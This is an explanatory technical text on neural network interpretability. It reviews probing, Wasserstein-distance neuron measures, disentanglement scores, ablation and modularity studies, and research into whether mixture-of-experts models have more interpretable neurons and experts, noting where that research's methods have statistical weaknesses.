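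If F1 is low at *k* = 1 and high at *k* = 3, the concept may be in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in an early layer of a language model that all respond to the phrase "social security", but each also responds to many other phrases, sometimes more strongly. To see why three neurons work better than one, suppose each neuron has a value of 1 for "social security", 1.5 for a different unrelated phrase, and 0 for everything else. No threshold on a single neuron can accept "social security" and reject that neuron's other phrase. But the sum of the three is 3 for "social security" and 1.5 for each of the other phrases, so a threshold of 2 separates them.

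The same gap can appear without entanglement, when every neuron has a clear meaning. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players. A probe for the combined concept would do badly with one neuron and well with three. Or a model might represent "athlete" with a separate neuron for each sport. Researchers can recognise the athlete case because only one of the neurons is active for each athlete. That test can't distinguish the soccer case from superposition, because all three neurons are active together.

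A high score at *k* = 1 doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic either. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. When Gurnee and colleagues counted everything that activated it, paper titles made up less than half, and the rest were section titles. The probe's score didn't reflect this because its negative examples were random words, few of which came from section titles. The neurons for two-word phrases such as "social security" also looked almost perfect on the probe's data but responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

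### The shape of a neuron's outputs

Probing requires someone to choose the concepts in advance. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, proposed a measure that needs no concepts. They record a neuron's outputs over a large text, before the activation function, and rescale them to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The measure is the distance between these outputs and a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve:

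*W* = ∫₀¹ |*F*⁻¹(*z*) − Φ⁻¹(*z*)| d*z*

Here *F*⁻¹(*z*) is the value that a share *z* of the neuron's outputs fall below, and Φ⁻¹(*z*) is the same value for the bell curve. In practice, the distance is the average gap between the sorted outputs and an equal number of sorted values from a bell curve, compared position by position. A neuron that outputs −1 half the time and +1 the other half has a distance of about 0.54. In the language model Llama-2-7B, Sawmya and colleagues show a typical neuron with a distance of 0.050 and an unusual one with 0.524. They call neurons like the unusual one Wasserstein neurons, after the distance.

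They consider these neurons entangled because they give very different outputs for similar inputs. Another measure, mapping difficulty, captures this directly. For each pair of inputs, it divides the difference in the neuron's outputs by the difference in the inputs, and then averages over all pairs:

MD = mean of (|*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ| / median output difference) / (‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖ / largest input difference)

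Suppose the median output difference is 2 and the largest input difference is 10. Two inputs 1 apart with outputs 4 apart contribute (4/2) / (1/10) = 20. Two inputs 5 apart with outputs 2 apart contribute 2.

The two measures mostly pick out the same neurons. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) listed the top 1 percent of neurons by each measure in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Of the neurons on either list, 67 to 83 percent were on both, depending on the layer. When they replaced mapping difficulty with simpler descriptions of the distribution's shape, the overlap was only 24 to 53 percent for lopsidedness and 8 to 28 percent for kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are.

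Sawmya and colleagues also tested whether the distance predicts how a network reacts to pruning, which sets many of its weights to zero. In Llama-3-8B, pruning the 3 percent of neurons with the greatest distance did more damage than pruning random neurons, those with the largest weights, or those with the most variable outputs. They then sorted each layer's inputs into clusters and gave each cluster its own pruned copy of the layer, which makes the layer a mixture of experts with the clustering as its gate. With 90 percent of the weights removed, the copies reproduced the original outputs 77 percent better than a single pruned layer for the neuron with a distance of 0.524, but only 18 percent better for the typical neuron.

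In one layer of a smaller model, separating the inputs into clusters lowered the median Wasserstein neuron's distance within each cluster by 42 percent, but its mapping difficulty by only 9 percent.

None of these tests measured whether a person could understand the neurons, and the distance is a poor guide to that. A neuron that is on for a single feature, present in 1 percent of inputs, and off otherwise is perfectly monosemantic, but its distance is about 0.85, higher than that of the unusual neuron in Llama-2-7B. The distance is only about 0.05, the same as the typical neuron's, for a highly polysemantic neuron that adds up 100 independent features, each present half the time, because the sum of many independent contributions approaches a bell curve. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses the shape of a distribution in the opposite way. Its method calculates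 how strongly a neuron's weights promote each word in the vocabulary, and looks for directions whose effects are as far from a bell curve as possible, because those directions act on only a few words.

Kong and colleagues also found that many Wasserstein neurons, which make fine distinctions and are hard to prune, are easy to describe. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, one neuron separates the word "and" from other words, another picks out punctuation, and a third responds to determiners such as "the".

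### Scores for known factors

When researchers know which factors vary in the data, such as the colour and shape of objects in artificial pictures, they can check whether each factor has its own neuron. A common score is the mutual information gap (MIG), which compares the two neurons that reveal the most about a factor *g*:

MIG = average over factors of [*I*(*g*; best neuron) − *I*(*g*; second-best neuron)] / *H*(*g*)

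*I* is the mutual information and *H*(*g*) is the total information in the factor, which is 1 bit for two equally likely colours. The score is 1 if each factor has one neuron that gives complete information about it and no other single neuron gives any.

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, point out that such scores miss information spread over several neurons. Their example uses XOR, an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose neuron A stores the colour, and neurons B and C have these values:

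| Colour | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yellow | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all four rows are equally likely, neither B nor C alone gives any information about the colour, because each is 0 or 1 equally often for both colours. The MIG for colour is therefore 1, the maximum, with 1 bit for A and 0 for the second-best neuron. But B and C together determine the colour exactly, since they are equal for blue and different for yellow, so removing neuron A would not remove colour from the network.

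To detect this, Mahon and colleagues propose neuron knockout. They train one nonlinear classifier to predict the factor from all the neurons and another to predict it from all except the matched one. The score is the difference in accuracy. In the XOR example, both classifiers are always right, so the score is 0. If B and C were noise, removing A would lower accuracy from 100 to 50 percent, so the score would be 50 points.

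Mahon and colleagues also found that common scores can match two factors to the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and random for blue circles and yellow squares. It predicts both colour and shape with 75 percent accuracy, so these scores treat it as the neuron for both. If a second neuron learns to predict shape with 70 percent accuracy, the network has moved closer to one neuron per factor, but MIG and two similar scores go down. Mahon and colleagues avoid this by requiring a different neuron for each factor. Their scores were the best predictors of whether a model could recognise new combinations, such as a yellow circle after training only on blue circles, blue squares and yellow squares.

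Some factors need more than one neuron. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a position in space, which has at least two coordinates. MIG penalises representing a factor with several neurons, because the second-best neuron is then nearly as informative as the best. The paper uses a score that is high whenever each neuron carries information about only one factor, however many neurons share that factor. All these scores need a list of factors and assume that a disentangled factor lines up with individual neurons.

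### Ablation and double dissociation

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. Saha and colleagues trained ten small networks to report either the motion or the colour in each input, depending on a cue. In each network, the direction in activation space that best predicted the motion signal accounted for 77 percent of the signal's variation, but removing this direction changed the network's accuracy by less than half a point.

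Ablating part of a network directly tests whether the network depends on it. When Gurnee and colleagues set their French neuron to zero in a model with 70 million parameters, the loss on French text rose by 8 percent, while the loss on other text barely changed. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, ablating one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent. Such a small effect could mean that other neurons perform the same function, as in the XOR example.

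A large effect can also mislead, because the damage may be general or one task may simply be more fragile. Double dissociation controls for this by requiring the opposite pattern from a second part. Saha and colleagues measure it with an index:

DDI = max(min(Δ₁, Δ₂) − max(*c*₁, *c*₂), 0)

Δ₁ is the drop in accuracy on task 1 after ablating the part for task 1, and *c*₁ is the drop on task 1 after ablating the part for task 2. Δ₂ is the drop on task 2 after ablating the part for task 2, and *c*₂ is the drop on task 2 after ablating the part for task 1. The index is positive only if the smaller of Δ₁ and Δ₂ exceeds the larger of *c*₁ and *c*₂.

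Kong and colleagues looked for a double dissociation between grammar and other abilities in language models. In each layer, they took the 1 percent of neurons with the greatest Wasserstein distance and set only their negative values to zero. The activation functions in these models, unlike ReLU, let some negative values through. As a control, they did the same to enough of the neurons with the smallest distances to raise the models' overall prediction error by the same amount, which took 40 percent of the neurons in Llama and 20 percent in Qwen. The grammar test asks which of two sentences is grammatical, so guessing scores 50 percent. The other row for each model averages eight tests of subjects such as science and common sense.

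| Model | Test | Intact (%) | Greatest-distance neurons ablated (%) | Control neurons ablated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | grammar | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | other abilities | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | grammar | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | other abilities | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |

In Llama, the intended drops are 29.2 points on grammar and 10.5 on other abilities, and the larger unintended drop is 3.9, so the index of Saha and colleagues would be 0.105 − 0.039, or about 0.07. This is a double dissociation, but the grammar neurons also matter for other tasks. In Qwen, the index would be 0 because ablating the grammar neurons hurt other abilities slightly more than ablating the control neurons did.

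### Computations that lie across neurons

All the ablations so far remove whole neurons. Suppose a network computes two unrelated quantities, A and B, and stores them in two neurons as mixtures, with coefficients that Whittington and colleagues use for one of their neurons:

- neuron 1 = 0.8A − 0.6B
- neuron 2 = 0.6A + 0.8B

Each neuron mixes A and B, but a later layer can still recover both exactly, because 0.8 × neuron 1 + 0.6 × neuron 2 = A, and −0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 = B. If a researcher sets neuron 1 to zero, the later layer gets 0.36A + 0.48B instead of A, and 0.48A + 0.64B instead of B. Setting neuron 2 to zero also breaks both computations.

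If we rotate the axes so that one points along A and the other along B, setting the A axis to zero leaves neuron 1 at −0.6B and neuron 2 at 0.8B. The later layer then gets 0 for A and exactly B for B. The two computations were already separable before the rotation, but along directions that combine both neurons.

Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity. A network has unit-level modularity if each computation has its own set of neurons, orthogonal modularity if a rotation separates the computations, and linear modularity if separating them takes a more general reversible map, which can also stretch and skew the space. The blended modules from the identification problem, 1.5A − 0.5B and 1.5B − 0.5A, are an example of linear modularity. No rotation can separate A and B there, because rotations preserve angles and the directions of A and B are not at right angles.

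To find such a separation, Saha and colleagues train a map that divides the activations into a block for each of two tasks and a leftover block. They train it to let a simple linear readout perform each task from that task's block. They then run the original network on new trials. At every time step, they apply the map, set one block to zero, convert the result back to neuron activations and let the network continue.

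They did this with recurrent networks of 256 neurons that had learned 11 tasks from neuroscience. The main comparison used two unrelated tasks, pointing in the opposite direction from a signal and reporting which of two signals was stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is never negative, and others used tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1.

| What gets ablated | DDI in softplus networks | DDI in tanh networks |
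|---|---|---|
| sets of whole neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| blocks after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| blocks after a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, even a trained search for the best grouping of whole neurons reached an index of only 0.08. In the motion and colour networks, which also used tanh, only the general linear map gave an index noticeably above zero, at about 0.28. Neurons and rotations did not. Guessing scores 50 percent on this task, so the index could not have been much above 0.37. Ablating the motion block lowered accuracy on motion from 87.2 to 50.8 percent and on colour to 83.6 percent, while ablating the colour block mainly lowered accuracy on colour.

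So a computation doesn't need its own neurons to be separable from others. For the pair of unrelated tasks, these results contradict earlier studies, which concluded that tanh networks lack modules because few of their neurons specialise. The results also weaken part of the case for gated networks, since an ordinary network may already keep its computations apart. A gate adds a division that is visible without searching for a map.

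Whittington and colleagues offer a possible reason for the difference between softplus and tanh. Suppose A and B are independent and each ranges from −1 to 1. The mixture 0.8A − 0.6B can fall to −1.4, so a neuron that cannot go negative needs a constant offset of 1.4 to represent it. A neuron that represents A alone needs an offset of only 1. Both neurons have the same variance, but the mixed one has higher average activity. Training that keeps activity low would therefore favor neurons that represent one variable each. Tanh neurons can go negative and need no offset, so this reason does not apply to them. The proof covers linear representations with an explicit pressure toward low activity, which the softplus networks may not have had.

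### Whether the search finds what it is trained to find

Researchers choose the two tasks and then train a map to separate them, so a flexible enough map might create a separation that the network doesn't have. Ablation on new trials is one safeguard. If the map merely relabels the activations, removing the part it assigns to one task would not make the network fail at that task and still succeed at the other.

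Saha and colleagues also checked whether the search could fail. In the motion and colour networks, the average index was 0.261 for maps learned from the true answers, 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers, and 0.0009 for 100 random maps per network that stretched the space by the same amounts but in different directions. The search also failed, as it should, for pairs of tasks that share a core computation, such as comparing two signals with and without a delay between them. The index for these pairs never exceeded 0.052, even when they picked the best setting for each pair.

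They ran similar controls on image models, trying to separate what a picture shows from its artistic style. In the model Swin-Base, an image's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style 16.1 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content block did. The ratio was 7.2 after a rotation, 1.1 for groups of whole neurons, and close to 1 when they shuffled the labels. The method also correctly failed to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's class, because the content determines the class.

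These controls make it unlikely that the map creates the separation, but the evidence from images is weaker than the evidence from the small recurrent networks. Saha and colleagues did not ablate the blocks in image or language models and only checked which images or sentences were close together. The maps sometimes stretched some directions about 10,000 times as much as others. The separation also failed almost completely in ResNets, a common family of image models.

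The method also cannot discover modules that nobody has thought of, because a person chooses the two functions for each test. An index above zero means that the network can lose one function without losing the other. The method does not explain how either block works, and each block's name comes from the labels. Part of the computation may belong to neither block. When Saha and colleagues ablated the leftover block in the motion and colour networks, accuracy fell by about 15 points on both tasks.

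## Whether neurons inside experts are easier to read

Elhage and colleagues expected mixtures of experts to have less superposition than dense networks, which run all their neurons on every input. Researchers have tested this on small artificial networks with known features, and on language models, where they have to probe for concepts.

### Experts in toy networks

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) extended the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues to mixtures of experts. The input is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The gate picks *k* experts, and each compresses the list to *m* numbers, where *m* is less than *n*, then tries to restore it. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on important features.

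Each expert stores a feature as a direction in its *m*-dimensional space. A length near 1 means the expert stores the feature fully, and a length near 0 means it hardly stores it. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic when an expert stores it with little overlap with other features. This is looser than the usual meaning, because a neuron could still respond to several features.

In one comparison, a dense network and a mixture of three experts each had six hidden dimensions in total and 20 features to store. The dense network stored ten features, and any of them could interfere with any other. The experts stored eight, and features in different experts could not interfere because only one expert ran at a time.

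The researchers then compared networks with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total, divided among 1, 4, 10 or 20 experts. The number of features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose. Their measure is

features per dimension = (1/*k*) · Σ *p*ₑ · ‖*W*ₑ‖² / *m*

where ‖*W*ₑ‖² is roughly the number of features that expert *e* stores. They describe *p*ₑ both as the probability that the expert runs and as its average gate weight. The probabilities add up to *k*, but the gate weights add up to 1, and the networks with 4, 10 and 20 experts used *k* = 1, 2 and 5. If *p*ₑ is the gate weight, three networks that each stored exactly one feature per dimension would score 1, 0.5 and 0.2, so part of the decline could come from the formula.

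The mixtures had less superposition than the dense network, but they reconstructed their input less accurately at every level of sparsity. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a mixture that would avoid both superposition and error by having a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 100 features and at most ten present at once, it would need about 17 trillion experts.

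To count monosemantic features, the researchers trained 200 networks, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each. In 100 of the networks, the gate's weights started out random. In the other 100, the gate started out with a set of features assigned to each expert.

| Monosemantic features in an expert | Experts with a random start (of 1,000) | Experts with an assigned start (of 1,000) |
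|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 | 13 | 47 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

An expert with ten dimensions can represent ten features without overlap, but the average expert had only 0.7 monosemantic features with random initialization and 1.0 with assigned initialization. Even in this simple setting, experts mostly used superposition.

The assignment also affected which features an expert stored cleanly. In networks with 20 features and four experts, Chaudhari and colleagues assigned the five most important features to the first expert. That expert stored four of them cleanly, while the other experts stored none of theirs cleanly. When each expert started with five random features, it stored only the most important of them cleanly. When all features were equally important, the experts put all of them in superposition, though the assigned features overlapped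 somewhat less than the rest.

### Probing 12 language models

The most direct evidence from real models comes from *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), which compared six dense language models with six mixtures of experts. It used *k*-sparse probes, which predict a concept from at most *k* neurons. The 58 concepts were 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of the typesetting language LaTeX (such as superscripts), 20 elements of code (such as loops) and 10 simple properties of text (such as containing a digit).

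For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They trained probes on every layer of the dense models and on every expert of the mixtures, with *k* doubling from 1 to 64. For each concept and each *k*, they kept only the score of the best layer or expert. They matched models by the number of active parameters, meaning those that process each token.

The experts scored higher than dense models in nearly every comparison and in all four concept categories. The gap was widest at *k* = 1, where a single neuron in the best expert often identified a concept almost perfectly. Dense models needed more neurons to reach similar scores.

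A mixture of experts might have more interpretable neurons just because it has more parameters in total. Herbst and colleagues tested this within the OLMo family, open models from one developer. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, clearly outscored OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses all of its 7 billion. The researchers also found that scores rose as the share of active experts fell. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of the 128 experts in each layer (about 0.06), had cleaner neurons than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of 8 (0.25), though Mixtral still did better than its dense counterparts. They concluded that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic, and that the industry's move towards sparser models is making them easier to interpret.

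### The gate's share of the score

The probes on an expert used only the tokens that the gate had sent to that expert, whereas the probes on a dense model used all 5,000. Herbst and colleagues did this to measure the neurons on the inputs they process in practice, but the score then depends on which tokens the gate sends as well as on the neuron.

Suppose a neuron responds to both superscripts and Korean text. In a dense network, Korean tokens would lower its score as a detector of superscripts. In a mixture of experts, the gate may send Korean text to a different expert, and the same neuron then gets a perfect score. This helps anyone interpreting the model, because the neuron never runs on Korean text. However, the neuron's weights are no less entangled, and its meaning depends on a gate that may be hard to describe.

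The filter can also raise the score of a neuron that carries no information. The 5,000 tokens are balanced between the concept and other tokens, but those that reach one expert may not be, and the paper doesn't describe any rebalancing. Suppose 95 of every 100 tokens that reach an expert are superscripts. A probe that always predicts "superscript" has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.97. On the balanced set, the same probe would score 0.67.

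How much the gate sorts tokens in this way probably depends on the layer. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) split the gate's input into the part that can affect routing and the part that cannot. In six mixtures of experts, a token's identity, language and position lay mostly in the part that cannot, especially in the middle layers. Most of the 58 concepts are surface properties of this kind, so this sorting may matter less for experts in the middle of a model than for those near its beginning and end. Herbst and colleagues took the best expert from any layer.

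### More places to look

A mixture of experts also offers far more candidates for the best score. The table gives the number of layers or experts that Herbst and colleagues searched in four of their models, and the number of neurons these contain. A quarter of the 5,000 tokens were test data, and the fourth column shows how many test tokens would reach each expert if the gate spread them evenly. The last column gives the typical best score among all the candidates if every candidate's probe were truly right 80 percent of the time, so any excess over 80 percent is luck.

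| Model | Candidates searched | Neurons | Test tokens per candidate | Typical best accuracy if all are truly 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 352,256 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 3,670,016 | 312 | 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 4,718,592 | 78 | 95% |

Sparser models therefore gain the most from luck, because they have more experts to choose from and fewer test tokens for each. The order in the last column matches the one that Herbst and colleagues attribute to sparse routing. The calculation doesn't show that their results are due to luck. Real gates spread tokens unevenly, and an expert that handles a concept gets many of that concept's tokens, which makes the expert's score more reliable. But the trend with sparsity is hard to interpret unless the researchers choose the expert on one set of tokens and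 score it on another, and the paper describes only a training set and a test set.

A larger search would raise the best score even without luck, because the best of a million neurons is likely to be better than the best of 350,000. The OLMo comparison matches total parameters but does not remove this advantage, because OLMoE has three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B and 32 times as many candidates.

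The best score is also weak evidence about the typical neuron. Herbst and colleagues call it an upper bound on interpretability. At *k* = 1, it depends on at most 58 neurons per model, one for each concept, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 4.7 million. The rest could be as polysemantic as the neurons in a dense network.

### A second probing study

*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) applied the same method to 20 user preferences, such as a formal or a casual style. It compared OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral with dense models that have a similar number of active parameters. The experts again did better, with a larger gap in the OLMo and Qwen families than for Mixtral, and the gap was still wide at *k* = 1.

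This study avoids some of the first study's problems. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes, so a probe that always gives the same answer scores only 50 percent. It also has about 50,000 tokens per class instead of 2,500. If the tokens were independent, luck would add about 4 points to the score of the best Qwen3 expert in the example above, instead of 15. The real figure is probably higher, because the tokens come from about 100 responses per class and all the tokens in a response share a label.

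Islam and colleagues kept the filter and also chose the best expert by its score on the test data. They acknowledge that having more candidates favours mixtures of experts, particularly at *k* = 1. They present choosing on the test data as a way to reduce this problem, but that choice is what allows luck to affect the final score. They add that the dense models had different training data, so the architecture may not explain the whole gap.

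The two studies support the claim that, for many simple concepts, at least one expert in a mixture of experts has a neuron that separates the concept from the other tokens that reach that expert, and does so better than the best single neuron in a dense model of similar active size. Neither study shows that expert neurons are less polysemantic on average, or that sparser routing is the cause of this difference.

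### Concepts shared among experts

A probe on one expert also doesn't show whether other experts handle the same concept. Suppose a text contains 1,000 superscripts, the gate divides them evenly among ten experts, and each expert has one neuron that responds to all the superscripts it receives and to nothing else. Each neuron then has an F1 of 1 on its own expert's tokens, but only 0.18 over the whole text, because it finds only a tenth of the superscripts. Someone who removed one of these neurons to make the model lose the concept would affect only a tenth of the cases.

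Herbst and colleagues estimate how many experts handle each concept by counting those that score within 95 percent of the best one. An expert can be counted even if it receives very few of the concept's tokens, so the count does not show how the concept is divided among them. They acknowledge that some superposition probably remains inside experts and could also occur between them.

Experts can also share a concept on a single token, because the layer adds up the outputs of all the experts that ran. Two studies have compared these summed outputs with those of dense models. In *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained both kinds of model on the same 10 billion tokens, with nearly the same amount of computation per token. The mixture ran 38 of 768 small experts per layer. A language model read passages in which one number of a layer's output was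 high, described what they had in common, and rated how well the description fitted new passages. To correct for vague descriptions that fit almost anything, the researchers also rated a description borrowed from another output number:

specificity = (score of own description − score of borrowed description) / (1 − score of borrowed description)

The mixture of experts' descriptions scored 0.630 on their own passages and 0.495 on other passages, for a specificity of 0.27. The dense model's scored 0.573 and 0.317, for a specificity of 0.37. The mixture's descriptions fitted their own passages better than the dense model's did, but they were less specific because they also fitted other passages better. The mixture's outputs were also no easier to describe than random mixtures of the same outputs, which had a specificity of 0.29. This result comes from one trained copy of each model. It doesn't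 contradict the probing studies, because an expert's neurons can each have a clear meaning even if the sum of 38 experts' outputs does not.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a dense model and a mixture of experts, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters. They compared the two with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for both models and shows which features are shared and which belong to only one. They found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 only in the dense model and 910 only in the mixture. Features found only in the mixture were active more often than the shared ones, and those found only in the dense model were active less often. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the mixture's features are more specialised, but they did not examine what any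 of the features meant, and a feature that is active more often is not obviously more specialised.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured how many experts contribute to each feature. They trained sparse autoencoders with 1,048,576 latents on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because the output is a weighted sum over experts, the activation of each latent splits exactly into one contribution per expert, plus a constant. They called an expert dominant for a latent if it supplied at least 20 percent of the positive contributions on average. In layer 30, 62 percent of latents had one dominant expert, 23 percent had two, about 1 percent had three or more, and 14 percent had none. In the other two layers, 7 and 4 percent had none.

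Most latents therefore depend on one or two experts, but rarely on one alone. For a typical active latent in layer 30, the largest contributing expert supplied 51 percent of the positive total. A probe restricted to that expert's neurons would miss the rest.

The same figures suggest that experts still rely heavily on superposition. In layer 30, about 650,000 latents have a single dominant expert. That is an average of about 5,100 for each of the 128 experts, which have only 768 neurons each. Some of these latents may be fragments of the same feature, since large dictionaries tend to split features. But even if only one in five were a distinct feature, the average expert would have about 1,000 features for its 768 neurons.

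## What experts in language models specialise in

If an expert holds more features than it has neurons, reading each neuron separately will not show what the whole expert does. Its features could all concern Java code or have nothing in common. Five studies published in 2026 examined whole experts, and their conclusions range from experts that are hard for people to describe to experts with tasks as narrow as closing brackets in LaTeX. They disagree partly because some researchers examined the tokens that the gate sends to an expert, while others examined what the expert adds to the model's computation.

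### How the gate picks an expert

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues start from the fact that the gate is a matrix *P*, which multiplies a token's hidden state *h* to give one score per expert. A fixed matrix can stretch the difference between two hidden states only by a limited factor, written ‖*P*‖, so

‖*Ph*₁ − *Ph*₂‖ ≤ ‖*P*‖ · ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖

For the four-expert gate in the earlier top-k example, ‖*P*‖ is 1.70. The hidden states (1, 2) and (1.1, 2) are 0.1 apart, so their scores can be at most 0.17 apart. The scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 for the first token and 2.1, 0.9, 0.55 and −0.45 for the second. They are 0.16 apart, and experts 1 and 2 run for both tokens.

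Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version:

‖*Ph*₁ − *Ph*₂‖ ≤ ‖*P*Π‖ · ‖Π(*h*₁ − *h*₂)‖ + ‖*P*(*I* − Π)(*h*₁ − *h*₂)‖

Π keeps only the directions in which the hidden states of real text vary most, and the last term covers the rest. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, keeping 1,200 directions made the last term almost zero. The actual differences between scores were still far below the limits from either formula, so direct measurement is better evidence. In five models, pairs of tokens with similar hidden states got similar scores.

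The formulas limit the scores, but the gate uses their ranking, so a tiny change can swap two experts with nearly equal scores. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 main directions of the hidden states, most tokens kept the same top-ranked expert, but more than 40 percent got a different sixth-ranked one.

Tokens with different hidden states can use the same experts. The gate in Qwen3-30B-A3B turns a hidden state of 2,048 numbers into 128 scores, so the hidden state can change in at least 1,920 independent directions without changing any score. Wang and colleagues plot many pairs of tokens with different hidden states and similar scores, although they describe similar hidden states as both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use.

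The gate chooses experts based on the hidden state, which explains why researchers keep finding experts that seem to specialise in code or mathematics. Texts from a mathematics collection and from ordinary web pages have different hidden states, so they go to different experts, and the gate needs no separate mechanism for sorting by subject. The same word can also go to different experts in different contexts. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer, the gate in the first layer sent the word "apple" to many of the same experts in an everyday text and a programming text. The overlap was smaller in later layers, where the hidden state reflects more of the context.

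Wang and colleagues expected solutions to the same problem to use the same experts. They took solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions and ran them through three mixtures of experts. For each solution, they listed the smallest set of experts that handled 80 percent of the routing. The overlap between two solutions is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list has 16 experts and they share 12, the overlap is 12/20, or 60 percent.

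Routing overlapped by about 60 percent between different models' solutions to the same question, which is no more than between one model's solutions to different questions. It overlapped much more between one model's repeated solutions to the same question. Which model wrote a solution therefore affects routing about as much as the question does.

However, the experts may still have describable jobs. For example, an expert that handles numbered lists is easy to describe, but two solutions would still use different experts if only one writer numbered the steps.

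Wang and colleagues conclude that experts are at least as hard to understand as hidden states, which researchers do not fully understand even in ordinary models. This conclusion is stronger than the mathematics supports. A gate with 128 scores depends on at most 128 of the hidden state's 2,048 directions, so explaining its choices requires understanding only those. They may be easier or harder to interpret than the rest.

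Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, studied six models and found little evidence that the gate gives each expert its own region of the space of hidden states. For each expert, they identified the 128 directions that capture most of the variation among the hidden states it receives. They measured how far apart these sets of directions are, from 0 for identical to 1 for perpendicular, and divided the average distance between experts by the variation inside a single expert. Separate regions with their own directions would give a ratio well above 1, but the ratio was between 0.78 and 1.06 in all 18 layers they examined. In layer 4 of OLMoE, for example, the sets of different experts were 0.838 apart on average. Sets fitted to small neighbourhoods of one expert's tokens were 0.876 away from that expert's overall set, which gives a ratio of 0.96.

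However, the measure ignores where an expert's tokens are centred. If one expert's tokens lie between 0 and 1 on some axis and another's lie between 9 and 10, both sets vary in the same direction, so the measure counts them as overlapping even though the gate separates them perfectly.

The gate's choices mattered despite the overlap. When Tian and colleagues replaced the chosen experts with others that handle similar numbers of tokens, the replacements' directions left between 1.01 and 1.90 times as much of the token's hidden state unexplained as the chosen experts' directions did. Experts can also compute different things from overlapping inputs. For example, one expert might double numbers between 0 and 1 while another squares them. In three of the models, Tian and colleagues added the chosen experts one at a time in the gate's order. Adding the next expert improved the prediction of the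 next token in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

### Describing an expert in one sentence

Herbst and colleagues tried to label whole experts in plain language. An expert may add little to a token routed to it, because its output can be close to zero. They therefore ranked tokens by the gate weight times the length of the expert's output vector. A token with a weight of 0.2 and an output of length 10 scores 2, while one with a weight of 0.6 and an output of length 2 scores 1.2.

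For each expert, researchers collected the 40 text snippets, each 32 tokens long, that contained the highest-scoring tokens. A language model read 20 of these snippets, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. The same model then received the label, ten of the remaining snippets and ten snippets from other experts in the layer, and judged which snippets fitted the label.

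Herbst and colleagues labelled about 1,100 experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. One expert completes the endings of chemical names, another suggests likely words after "and" or "or", and a third closes brackets in LaTeX. One expert in Qwen3 specialises in the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that most experts perform narrow tasks, rather than specialising in broad subjects such as biology or simply detecting particular tokens.

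These scores describe experts at their most active. The 2 million tokens of source text make 62,500 snippets, and both the label and its test come from the top 40, or 0.06 percent.

*RouterInterp* applied the same labelling procedure to ordinary inputs. For each expert, the test used 15 passages in which the expert ran on at least one token and 85 in which it never ran. The labels' average score was 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, and 19 percent of the OLMoE labels scored zero because they were too narrow.

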